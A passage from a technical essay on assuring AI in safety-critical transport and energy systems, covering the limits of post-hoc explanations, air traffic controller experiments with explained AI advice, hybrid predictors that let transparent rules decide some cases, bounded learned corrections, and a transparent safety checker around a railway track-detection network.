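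A method should pass this check, but passing proves little, since a heat map can depend on the parameters and still describe them wrongly. Sara Hooker and colleagues used a more demanding test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the pixels that each method ranked as most important, retrained the network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. Without retraining, accuracy might fall merely because the network had never seen images with blank patches. Several widely used methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

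Explanation methods can also contradict one another. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six of them on tables, text and images in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often differed on which features mattered most and whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements, and they had no principled way to resolve them. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure slightly different things. But a supplier could choose whichever explanation looks most reassuring, unless the safety case specifies the method in advance.

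Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and some similar methods can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, much as engineers do when they alter an image's background to see whether the output changes. The result of such a test still depends on how realistic the altered images are.

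### Computing time

SHAP's exact formula requires the model's output for every possible set of known features. Nine features form 512 sets, and the 25 columns in de Malefette's intrusion detector form more than 33 million. For most models, software therefore estimates the contributions from a sample of these sets, though a fast exact method exists for decision trees.

Even sampling may take too long on a train. If an image network takes 20 milliseconds per run and SHAP uses 2,000 runs, one explanation takes 40 seconds. At 100 km/h the train would travel about 1,100 metres in that time, more than twice its stopping distance. Grad-CAM could be fast enough because it needs only one run of the network and a backward calculation through its last layers. However, software that runs networks on embedded hardware often omits the backward calculation, because normally only training needs it. The developer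 would have to add it, verify it and show that it never delays detection.

*Explainable AI* reports that gradient-based versions of SHAP can handle hundreds of millions of points in fluid-flow simulations, a scientific task that doesn't have to finish in time for a train to brake. Developers, assessors and investigators can also run slow methods on recorded images in a laboratory.

### Explanations as evidence for certification

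Lefebvre Renard and colleagues trust only models that are interpretable by design because they regard a post-hoc explanation as a representation of a model's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. They cite as precedent a 1991 rule-based expert system for railway interlocking. Rules suit interlocking because engineers can state which routes conflict. The example does not apply to recognising a person in a camera image, so for that task their position would rule out the networks that currently work best.

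*Explainable AI* argues that explanations could support certification if engineers checked them against conservation laws and other known physical relationships. Engineers would also check whether explanations stayed stable under unfamiliar or extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent ones as a sign that the model was uncertain. The paper compares this to inspecting a structure instead of relying only on its past performance. It also warns that explanations can be "illusory" and says engineers should first test their faithfulness and stability.

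Some experimental evidence supports this view. The paper describes a project in which researchers used SHAP to find the structures that mattered most in a turbulent flow, then trained a controller to suppress them. This reduced drag more than training the controller to minimise drag directly, so SHAP must have identified something physically useful. However, better control is not evidence of how rarely a model will fail.

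If SHAP showed that higher speed reduced a model's prediction of a train's braking distance, engineers would be right to suspect a serious fault. But they could find the same fault by raising the speed input and watching the output, without relying on SHAP to describe the model accurately. Explanations are more useful for suggesting which relationships to test than for proving that those relationships are correct. Explanations of models that use camera images are even harder to check, because no physical law determines what a pedestrian looks like.

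*An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, a Canadian conference paper on nuclear plants, uses explanations to check whether a neural network's diagnosis of an abnormal plant state is trustworthy. One method calculates how relevant each plant parameter was to the diagnosis, and a second model uses these relevances to assess it. If the network diagnosed a leak mainly from a parameter that leaks do not affect, the second model might flag the result. But the second model is also trained on data and can fail on the same unfamiliar events. The paper's stated aim is to increase operators' trust, which would be harmful whenever the diagnosis was wrong.

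McDermid and colleagues had already identified this danger in 2021. They thought explanation methods could contribute to assurance, but warned that explanations presented as more rigorous or complete than they are would encourage unjustified trust. They also argued that an attribution does not justify a decision. If a model gives a feature a large weight, people still have to defend the data and training choices that produced that weight.

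Explanations of plans are easier to verify than explanations of classifications. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), an assurance case for a computer simulation of British airspace, includes the claim that the simulation's AI agents can explain their plans accurately enough. The explanations would show an expert the context of each instruction and the agent's plan for the aircraft, possibly with the smallest change in conditions that would have led to a different decision. Human assessments of the agents' planning are meant to show whether the explanations are valid. An agent may display a plausible plan that it isn't using, but engineers can check the plan afterwards against the instructions the agent issued, whereas they have no equally direct check for a heat map explaining a classification.

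### Reading a network from the inside

Some researchers try to work out what a network's internal units respond to and how they combine. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues found units in an image classifier that detected cars by combining the outputs of earlier units for windows and wheels. Similar work on a train's detector might show that its response to people depended on units that recognise platform edges. Most later research, including work from 2026, concerns language models. *Explainable AI* proposes a related approach for physical systems, in which a network compresses a flow into a few internal variables and SHAP identifies the parts of the real flow they correspond to.

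Engineers could do this work before installation, so the train's limited computing power would not prevent it. They would have to examine the version to be installed, though, because developers often round a network's parameters to make it run faster on embedded hardware. They would also have to explain nearly all of the network's behaviour before relying on the result, because a description that covers 99% of detections could still miss the mechanism behind a failure that occurs once in 1,000 obstacles.

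### Experiments with air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have taken part in more of these experiments than other operators. In the usual task, two or more aircraft are in conflict, meaning they will come too close unless the controller changes the course or altitude of at least one. During cruise, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

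How often air traffic controllers accept automated advice depends partly on their attitudes to automation and their personal habits, as well as on the quality of the advice. The European project MUFASA showed 16 controllers replays of their own solutions, disguised as the output of an automated system. The controllers accepted these more often than other solutions, but still rejected some of them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) investigated why with 14 controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

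MAHALO, a later European project, tested whether more transparent advice would help. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Some of the advice matched the individual controller's usual solutions, some matched the group's, and some came from a model that optimised the flight paths without considering either. Each controller saw every kind of advice on each of three displays. The simplest showed only the proposed heading. Another added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also explained the solution in text, including the intended distance between the aircraft.

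The researchers expected fuller displays to produce more positive responses. They found no significant overall effect of transparency, and the trend was in the opposite direction. The display also made no significant difference to workload or response time. Whether the advice suited the controller had a clearer effect, though controllers preferred different kinds of advice in different scenarios.

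The fullest display seems to have helped controllers notice when they disagreed with the advice. In one Italian scenario, the researchers grouped controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice's target. With the fullest display, controllers whose usual separation was close to the target mostly kept the proposed separation (median change of zero), while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help people decide whether advice is suitable, and that understanding advice better need not make them more likely to accept it.

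This is a sensible standard, but MAHALO did not test it on unsafe advice. The controllers mostly disagreed about margins, and a controller who widens a safe separation from 7 to 9 nautical miles has not caught an error. The results don't show whether the same display would reveal that the AI had overlooked a third aircraft.

### The ARTIMATION results

ARTIMATION, another European project, tested explanations on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students who had almost finished their training. An algorithm proposed a solution to each conflict between aircraft by generating many sets of flight paths, keeping mostly the best ones and recombining them. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three ways of presenting the algorithm's proposal. A plain display showed the new paths and the instructions to give. A heat map added the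 paths the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with alternatives.

The explanations did not improve participants' ratings of how well they understood why the algorithm had generated a solution. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings for easy conflicts were 4.33 with the plain display, 4.33 with the heat map and 4.22 with the storyboard. For hard conflicts, all three averages were 3.44. Participants also rated the solution itself as easier to understand on the plain display. Every average in this table is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that the averages cover nine participants rather than all 21.

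In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. They worried that the heat map could hide information on the radar screen and that studying an explanation could distract them from the rest of their sector. Among the students, six preferred the plain display, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Several participants thought the explanations would be more useful for training or planning than for live control. They also feared that controllers who came to trust the tool might stop checking its suggestions and lose skills.

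*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same 21 people, suggests the opposite. It compared only the plain display and the heat map, and found that mental workload, estimated from electrical activity in the brain, was significantly lower with the heat map. The choice of display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in this measure, because most of the variation was between people. Lower activity could mean either that the heat map made the problem easier or that participants thought about it less.

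Cartocci and colleagues also report that participants were significantly more willing to use the tool with the heat map. This contradicts the earlier paper, which used the same two questionnaire statements and found the plain display significantly more acceptable than the heat map. Both results are only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 and p = 0.033). The earlier result is more likely to hold for the experts, because they all preferred the plain display in interviews, as the later paper also acknowledges.

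Neither analysis shows whether the heat map made controllers safer. Participants judged for themselves whether the tool would improve their accuracy. They also had to look at each proposal for at least 30 seconds, while a controller at work may have to glance at one between radio calls.

### Two agents in simulated British airspace

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has looked more directly at whether controllers can spot poor decisions. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows written rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, calculates a complete plan for all the aircraft that affect one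 another. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision, listed the agent's recent instructions and, for Falcon, showed the planned paths.

Controllers used the display to diagnose Hawk's mistakes. Hawk once marked an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, a gain of one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. An acceptance rate would not have revealed this reasoning. Another time, they could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. A rule-based agent can therefore still puzzle an expert if its display shows only the instruction without the rule behind it.

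Falcon's complete plans were useful but harder to interpret, because each depended on the plans for many other aircraft. One controller said there was "a lot to interpret". The controllers also lost trust in an agent when it repeatedly acted late, even though they could see its behaviour. Procter and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. The study showed that controllers can find faults using this information, but it did not measure how many more faults the information helps them find, because it did not compare the displays with a version that had no explanation.

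### Pilots and continuous support

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested AI decision support with 32 professional pilots in a realistic setting. It examined recommendations and continuous support, which helps pilots reason towards a decision instead of giving them an answer. Continuous support helped the pilots think beyond the limits of the system, although it could be disrupted. Pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of support. In their comments, they favoured help with gathering information quickly over recommendations.

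These results concern forms of support rather than explanations, but they suggest a way to reduce the need for them. For example, if a flight has to divert, a display of each airport's weather, runway length and distance lets the pilot compare the airports without having to reconstruct an AI's reasons.

### Catching errors or agreeing more often

Experiments outside these industries have measured whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues asked people to classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When their own answer was right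 and the AI's was wrong, people without AI experience switched to the wrong answer in 73.3% of cases if they saw a text explanation. People with AI experience switched most often when the explanation was a bar chart, in 59.0% of cases.

People may also like explanations that do not change what they do. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that participants valued explanations and looked at them, but accepted about as many recommendations as before and were no more confident in their decisions. Those who thought the system's explanations were good also trusted it more. The paper compares this with earlier findings that giving a reason can raise trust regardless of its content. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor way to test explanations meant for a control room.

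Other results are more favourable. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations that were easy to check reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, but made little difference for easy mazes. Checking a marked path takes much less effort than solving a hard maze, so people had a reason to check.

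This could explain some of the results with controllers. A controller can use existing skills to check in a few seconds whether the aircraft marked by Hawk matter. Checking ARTIMATION's heat map means comparing many possible paths, which may take as long as solving the conflict. Similarly, a Grad-CAM picture would help a remote train operator reject a false alarm if it outlined an obviously empty patch of track. It would not help the operator find a person the system had missed, because the system would not have raised an alarm or produced a picture.

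Time also limits what operators can check. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the last time to decide for power grid operators as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. The same calculation works for railways. If a delayed train will reach a junction in six minutes and changing its route takes two, the dispatcher has four minutes to read the AI's proposal, compare alternatives and choose. In an emergency, the dispatcher may have only seconds.

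### What a better experiment would measure

A test of explanations should count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, because an overall score can hide a dangerous change. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them unsafe. Without explanations, controllers accept 90% of the safe proposals and half of the unsafe ones. With explanations, they accept 99% of the safe proposals and 80% of the unsafe ones. Their wrong decisions fall from 104 to about 18, but the unsafe proposals they accept rise from five to eight.

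Researchers would need about 40 independent decisions on unsafe proposals with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If only 1 proposal in 100 was unsafe, they would have to show controllers about 4,000 proposals with each display. They would therefore have to add more unsafe proposals, and controllers who see these often are likely to be more suspicious than they would be at work. The results could make explanations look safer than they are.

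Railways still lack even a basic experiment of this kind. AI4REALNET, a European project on railways, air traffic and power grids, has developed simulators and a common display for AI recommendations. According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the EU's research website CORDIS, the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators by September 2025, including measures of workload and trust. The report gives no results from train dispatchers or other operators.

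Nuclear researchers can use particularly realistic test facilities. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three studies in which licensed crews ran a full simulated power plant. The displays showed what interlocks, controllers and automated procedures were doing, rather than why a trained network had reached a diagnosis. A similar study could give crews correct and incorrect AI diagnoses, with and without explanations, and record which diagnoses they acted on and how long they took.

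## Letting a transparent model decide some of the cases

Developers who distrust post-hoc explanations can use the opaque model less often instead of trying to explain it. A hybrid predictor does this by letting a transparent model decide some cases. A related design makes every prediction with a physical equation, then corrects it with a learned model.

### The industrial case for hybrid AI

Companies that build critical systems often recommend such mixtures under the name hybrid AI. Thales (2024) argues that learned models lack transparency and robustness and need a lot of data, while systems of written rules handle uncertainty poorly. It says that building engineering knowledge and physical laws into a learned model should make the model easier to interpret, validate and eventually certify. Thales has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells AI for defence and aerospace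 and presents its mix of technical and domain expertise as an advantage over competitors.

A system can be called hybrid without any part of it being transparent. Thales applies the term to any method that combines two distinct approaches, including a language model that looks up documents and physics-informed neural networks, which learn from data while following equations such as those for heat flow. The equations narrow down what the network can learn, but training usually penalises violations without ruling them out, and nobody can interpret the trained network's parameters.

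Thales' *Maîtriser l'IA de confiance*, a later white paper, points out that simple rule-based systems have already passed certification under existing standards. A hybrid could benefit from this if its rules form a separate part. The paper adds that engineers have to test the interface between the parts and need new ways to test how the parts interact. For example, the rules might send the network a kind of case that was rare in its training data, even though each part passed its own tests.

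### How a hybrid predictor works

Each case goes to the transparent model first:

prediction(x) = T(x) if x lies in the region Ω, and B(x) otherwise

Here T is the transparent model, B is the opaque one, and Ω is the set of cases that T covers. The transparency share is the fraction of all cases that are in Ω. It is 0 if B is used alone and 1 if T is used alone.

Suppose a train monitors the temperature of its axle bearings. One rule classifies a bearing as normal below 50°C, and another stops the train above 90°C. A neural network handles the cases in between. The rules also determine which cases go to the network, so an engineer can always see why a case went there, though not why the network produced its output.

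Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, trained hybrids of this kind. The method starts with a finished opaque model and needs only its answers on the training cases. It then searches for a few rules that answer "yes" and a few that answer "no", repeatedly adding or removing a rule to minimise

share of wrong answers + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × transparency share

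The developer chooses the weights θ₁ and θ₂. If θ₁ is 0.01 and θ₂ is 0.1, a rule that covers another 20% of cases receives a penalty of 0.01 and a reward of 0.02, so it is worth adding if it raises the overall error rate by less than one percentage point. The weights determine how many extra errors the developer will accept for more transparency, and an assessor should ask who chose them and why. The formula also penalizes a missed obstacle and a false alarm equally.

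*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) added a version that uses a score instead of rules. The transparent model adds up a few weighted inputs. It answers "yes" if the total is above an upper threshold and "no" if it is below a lower one, and the opaque model decides the cases in between. Training penalises the gap between the thresholds, because a narrower gap leaves fewer cases to the opaque model.

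### How large the transparent share can be

Wang measured how many cases the rules could decide in place of an opaque model without losing accuracy. The tests used three kinds of opaque model on tabular data and a neural network on text. The ranges below show how the results varied between opaque models.

| Task | Cases | Accuracy of opaque model | Largest share without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 82% | 89–91% |
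| Juvenile delinquency | 4,023 | 90–91% | 61–82% |
| Reoffending after prison | 11,645 | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Tone of Yelp reviews | 1,000 | 76% | 43% |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 100,000 | 64% | 10–26% |

None of these hybrids needed more than five rules. In one of them, a single rule decided 78% of the delinquency cases.

Wang and Lin found that results varied similarly between tasks. When the task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, accuracy stayed almost flat until the transparency share reached about 50%. On the delinquency data, accuracy held until the share reached about 80%, then fell quickly. But on two other tasks, predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon and whether police would frisk someone they stopped, accuracy fell steadily as the share grew. On the coupon task, the best opaque model was right in 77% of cases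 and the best transparent one in 68%, so there may have been no large group of easy cases for the rules to decide.

Wang and Lin also report that accuracy on the delinquency data rose slightly, from 90.4% to 90.6%, when rules decided 80% of the cases. That is a difference of about two people in a test set of roughly 800, so it could easily be chance.

These methods search for rules partly at random, so repeated runs with the same settings can produce very different transparency shares. With one of them, a developer who wanted a share of at least 50% had to accept about 75% in half of the runs. This would be awkward in a safety case, which has to describe a particular, reproducible design. Ferry and colleagues addressed the problem with HybridCORELS, which lets the developer set a minimum share. For a given opaque model, it can also prove that no other list built from the same candidate rules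 scores better on the training data.

On the census income data and on employment data for 203,358 people in Texas, HybridCORELS let its transparent model decide about 70% of the cases with the same accuracy as the opaque model. This is better evidence than Wang's figures because Ferry and colleagues chose their models on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another. Wang seems to have picked the largest share from the test results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The 70% on the income data is also higher than the 50% that Wang and Lin found, possibly because HybridCORELS searches more thoroughly.

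The order of training matters too. Wang trained the opaque model first, which allows the rules to correct some of its known mistakes. Ferry and colleagues also tried training the rules first and then making the opaque model concentrate on the remaining cases. In their main comparison, an error on one of those cases counted about 2.7 times as much as an error on any other. On a dataset of 6,150 criminal offenders, this order produced hybrids that were more accurate than the opaque model alone. In one hybrid, three rules decided 43% of the cases and a random forest decided the rest. It was right in 68% of all cases.

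Accuracy can also fall sharply. Wang used 51,228 medical crowdfunding campaigns to predict which would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network was right in 96% of cases, but a hybrid in which seven rules decided 82% of the cases was right in only 77%. The rules must have been right in roughly 72 to 77% of the cases they decided. They were at a disadvantage because they used only information available at launch, while the network also had a week of daily data.

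One rule predicted failure for every campaign launched before the 18th of the month, and another for every campaign launched in June. These look like accidental patterns in the data, so the rules were inaccurate, but a reviewer could see at once what to question. Seeing that would be much harder with the network.

The aerospace companies Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier were partners in a project that helped fund Ferry and colleagues' work. However, all three papers tested their methods on people's behaviour, finances, health or writing. Even the best models were usually wrong in at least one case in ten, which suggests that the data was noisy, and noisy data favours simple models. Transparent models may not be able to decide such large shares of cases in obstacle detection, where the right answer is usually certain.

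Raw camera images are a further problem, and Wang and Lin say their models are not designed for them. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) got round this for photographs of birds by adding a decision tree to a concept bottleneck model. The tree identified the species from the concepts in 57% of cases, and an opaque model worked directly from the photograph in the rest. The hybrid was as accurate as a bottleneck model that used a 60,000-parameter network to identify species from concepts. Even in the cases the tree decided, though, only the step from concepts to species was transparent.

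### Why an intermediate share might work best

Ferry and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the best results from an intermediate transparency share. They assume that some hybrid makes no errors and, in the simplest version, that the developer already knows which cases its transparent part should cover. Let M be the number of training cases, C the transparency share, and H_s and H_c the numbers of simple and complex models to choose from. The probability that the trained hybrid errs on more than a share ε of new cases is then at most about

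H_c × [C + (1 − C)e^(−ε)]^M + H_s × [(1 − C) + C e^(−ε)]^M

This leaves out two terms that are negligible unless nearly all the cases go to one model. The first, for the risk of picking a bad complex model, grows with C because fewer training cases are left to identify the bad ones. The second, for the risk of picking a bad simple model, shrinks as C grows.

Suppose there are 1,000 simple models, a million complex ones and 600 training cases. The upper limit on the probability of an error rate above 5% is about 15% at a transparency share of 30%, 3% at 40%, and 37% at 50%, so the best share is near 40%. If there were more than a million complex models to choose from, the best share would be lower, because the complex part would need more of the data. With more training cases, it would be higher.

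The result compares hybrids only with one another, so it does not show that a hybrid should beat an opaque model used alone. If one of the complex models makes no errors, the standard limit for choosing among them without any rules is H_c × e^(−εM), which in this example is about one in ten million, far lower than for any of the hybrids. Ferry and colleagues call their formula loose and advise developers to look for the best share by experiment. The improvement on the offender data is better evidence that a hybrid can be more accurate, but it comes from one noisy dataset.

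### Where the errors fall

Overall accuracy can be high even when people can explain few of the errors. In a hypothetical example, a transparent model decides 30% of cases and gets 99% of them right, while an opaque model decides the other 70% and gets 97% right. Out of 1,000 cases, the transparent model gets 3 of its 300 wrong and the opaque model gets 21 of its 700 wrong. The overall accuracy is 97.6%, but the opaque model makes seven of every eight errors.

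Making the rules perfect would remove only 3 of the 24 errors. Even if the rules and the opaque model swapped their shares of the cases and kept the same accuracies, the opaque model would make 9 of the 16 errors. In practice its accuracy would probably fall as its share shrank, because the rules would decide the easier cases first.

Ferry and colleagues suggest that engineers could certify the rules and have a committee of experts verify the opaque decisions. The higher the transparency share, the fewer decisions the committee would have to check. This could work for predicting which point machines need maintenance, where a decision can wait a day, but it would not work for braking.

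### A physical equation with a learned correction

Trains, aircraft and reactors obey physical laws that engineers know well, which offers another way to divide the work. An equation makes every prediction, a learned model estimates how far the equation is off, and ordinary software limits the size of the correction:

prediction = p(x) + g(x), with g(x) kept between −b and +b

Here p is the equation, g the learned correction and b the limit. For example, a train braking from speed v at a steady deceleration a stops in v²/(2a). At 100 km/h and 0.77 metres per second squared, this is about 500 metres. A network could learn from past stops how wet rails or worn brakes change the distance. If the software limits the correction to 50 metres in either direction, the prediction will lie between about 450 and 550 metres, whatever the network computes.

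In this design, the equation and the network both contribute to every case, so the transparency share is not a useful measure. An engineer can instead state how much of each answer comes from the network, which in the braking example is never more than 50 metres.

NASA flew the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter, with a neural network that corrected its flight controller's commands. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the network learned in real time during flights in 2006 while the flight control system simulated failures. The controller used dynamic inversion. It took equations for how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces and solved them backwards to find the surface positions that would produce the response the pilot wanted. When the aircraft responded differently, the network adjusted the commands.

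The results were mixed. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes one test in which the aircraft suddenly became less stable in pitch. With the network switched on, the aircraft was more stable and followed the intended response more closely, but the network kept changing as the pilot continued to manoeuvre.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report a test with a simulated frozen stabilator, one of the movable surfaces of the horizontal tail. The network was meant to make a damaged aircraft safer. It generally improved the pitch response, but it also introduced a new danger, a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response amplify each other.

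NASA engineers later redesigned the correction. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found that the new version handled control-surface failures significantly better than both the earlier network and the controller without a network. The original problem therefore came at least partly from the earlier network's design and not from the general idea of adding a correction.

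EASA's current approach rules out learning in flight, so a European airliner could not use a system like this. A correction trained before flight and then left unchanged would avoid that restriction, but it could compensate only for kinds of damage its developers had anticipated.

### When the remaining cases are the dangerous ones

The main objection to hybrid predictors is that a transparency share does not reflect how dangerous the cases are. Wang's rule for 78% of the delinquency cases always predicted that a young person would not offend, so every prediction of an offence came from the opaque model. Similarly, the two rules in one of Wang and Lin's census hybrids decided 72% of the cases, and both predicted a low income.

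Nearly all images from a train's camera show a clear track, so a few rules that recognise an obviously empty track could give a hybrid model a transparency share of 99%, even though the opaque model might still have to find every obstacle.

The training method favours rules that cover many cases. A rule that covers a share s of the cases can correct errors in at most that share, which improves the score by at most s × (1 + θ₂). With the weights used earlier, a rule has to cover at least 0.9% of cases to offset the penalty for adding it. Ferry and colleagues also considered only candidate rules that covered a sizeable share of the data, at least 1% in the initial search. A rule for an obstacle that appears in 1 image in 10,000 would cover too few cases to be included. Engineers could write such rules by hand or give dangerous errors more weight, but none of the three papers tested either approach.

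The opaque model may also be weakest on the cases it receives. Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which cases a tree should pass to the opaque model. The simplest trains an ordinary tree, then passes on the branches where the opaque model does sufficiently better. On 15 real datasets, its accuracy differed from that of the more elaborate methods by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. It did worse than they did on an artificial dataset where the opaque model was much more accurate in some regions than in others. A camera system's accuracy is likely to be uneven in this way, since snow or darkness can affect it badly.

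The choice of which cases go to the opaque model is sometimes largely arbitrary. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) trained many hybrids with similar accuracy on data about people. The same person could get a transparent decision from some hybrids and an opaque one from others. The hybrids also sent some demographic groups to the opaque model much more often than others, especially when the transparent model decided an intermediate share of cases. In hybrids trained by exact search, imposing a limit on this difference reduced it with little loss of accuracy.

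Railway engineers could adapt the measure by replacing demographic groups with kinds of hazard. In a safety case, they would then report the transparency share separately for adults, children, cars and fallen trees, in daylight and at night. This would distinguish a hybrid with a share of 90% overall but 5% for people at night from one with 90% for both.

Even if a transparent model handles most of the hazards, the risk may not fall. Suppose a detector has a hazard rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the range for SIL 2, and engineers add a rule that brakes for 80% of obstacles. If the detector would have missed these obstacles as often as the others, the hazard rate falls to 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the range for SIL 3. But if the rule covers only obstacles that the detector would have found anyway, the rate does not change.

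A rule that declares the track clear can cause the system to miss an obstacle, because the system ignores the network's answer once the rule has decided. A rule that can only make the train brake cannot do this, though it can cause needless stops. The usual measure of transparency counts both kinds of rule equally, and training tends to favour rules that declare the track clear because clear track is so common.

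A bounded correction avoids much of this problem because it limits how much the network can change the result in every case, including rare ones that nobody foresaw. Thales wants safety objectives to set a limit on a learned model's worst credible error. Ordinary software can enforce such a limit on the correction without statistical evidence about the network. In the braking example, engineers could allow only corrections that lengthen the predicted distance. The network could then make the train brake earlier, but never later, than the equation alone would.

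This answers the objection only if every correction within the limit is safe and the equation is accurate enough on its own. If leaves on the rails lengthen the stopping distance to 800 metres, but the equation predicts 500 and the network can correct it by at most 50, the train will still brake too late. A larger limit could cover such cases, but it would also allow larger mistakes unless the correction could only lengthen the predicted distance.

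Small errors can also accumulate. If a network wrongly adds 0.1 metres per second squared to a train's acceleration for a minute, the train will be travelling 22 km/h too fast and will be 180 metres too far along the track. The NF-15B's oscillations show that the timing of a correction can matter as well as its size. For control systems, engineers therefore have to limit how quickly a correction may change and how long it may last, then show that the whole system remains stable.

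Some tasks have no equation whose prediction a network could correct. One example is deciding whether a person is standing on the track. The answer is either yes or no, so the network's influence on it cannot be limited to a small amount.

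## Putting a transparent safety checker around an opaque model

If engineers cannot limit the size of a neural network's error, they can still require a safety checker to accept each answer before the train acts on it. The safety argument then depends on the checker, so the network can stay opaque.

The reason for adding a checker is that neural networks perform too poorly to be trusted alone. *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (2022) examined one railway and one automotive example and found that performance in both fell far short of what safety required. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, George Pappas calls for "safety filters, guardrails" wherever safety-critical systems use machine learning.

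The railway designs below build on *Certified Control* (2021), by Daniel Jackson and colleagues. It requires the AI to provide a certificate with each proposal, containing the evidence a small program needs to confirm the proposal. For a car that follows lane markings, the certificate could give the positions of the two lines. Finding the lines in an image may take a neural network, but a short conventional program can test whether they are parallel.

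### The CLEARSY track detector

CLEARSY, a French company that builds safety software, applied this idea to trains in a three-year project for the International Union of Railways (UIC). The project began in late 2022, according to the company's web page *Artificial Intelligence*. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) presents the resulting prototype, which calculates how far ahead the track is clear.

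A camera at the front of the train takes a picture, and a U-Net, a neural network that labels every pixel, marks the path of the track. The team trained it from scratch on 650 images from a train simulator game. Its accuracy was about 90%, and Henon concedes that the training set was small and unbalanced.

The safety controller receives this path together with a picture from a second front camera. It looks for rail edges in the second picture, but only along the two lines the network proposed. It then checks that the lines are 1,435 mm apart, which is the standard gauge, that they are parallel even in a curve, and that they do not turn or climb more sharply than a railway can. If the path passes, the controller calculates the distance to the end of the path and sends it to the train; otherwise, it sends zero.

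The geometry is that of a simple pinhole camera. Rails at a distance of d metres appear

gap in pixels = f × 1.435 / d

apart, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If f is 1,000, the gap is about 14 pixels at 100 metres but only 3 at 500 metres. At that range, an error of one pixel in either direction could put the rails anywhere between about 370 and 770 metres away. Henon acknowledges that the prototype is inaccurate at a distance because its cameras have no zoom.

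The safety argument starts from the requirement that the distance sent to the train must always be shorter than the distance that is actually free. Henon divides this into four claims: any path the controller accepts is free track, the distance formulas are right, the code implements them without bugs, and the hardware runs the code correctly. None of these claims is about the network, and CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety "relies solely on the controller".

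A bad proposal from the network therefore reduces availability. If the network marks a hedge as track, the controller finds no rails there and the train slows or stops. An accuracy of 90% would be far too low for a detector that controlled the brakes directly, but here it mostly determines how often the train can run at full speed.

The design also simplifies the check by looking for rails instead of obstacles. An obstacle can look like anything, so no short program can confirm that a picture contains none, but a short program can confirm that two rails are visible. Henon's first claim is the assumption that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train, so that seeing the rails means the track is free.

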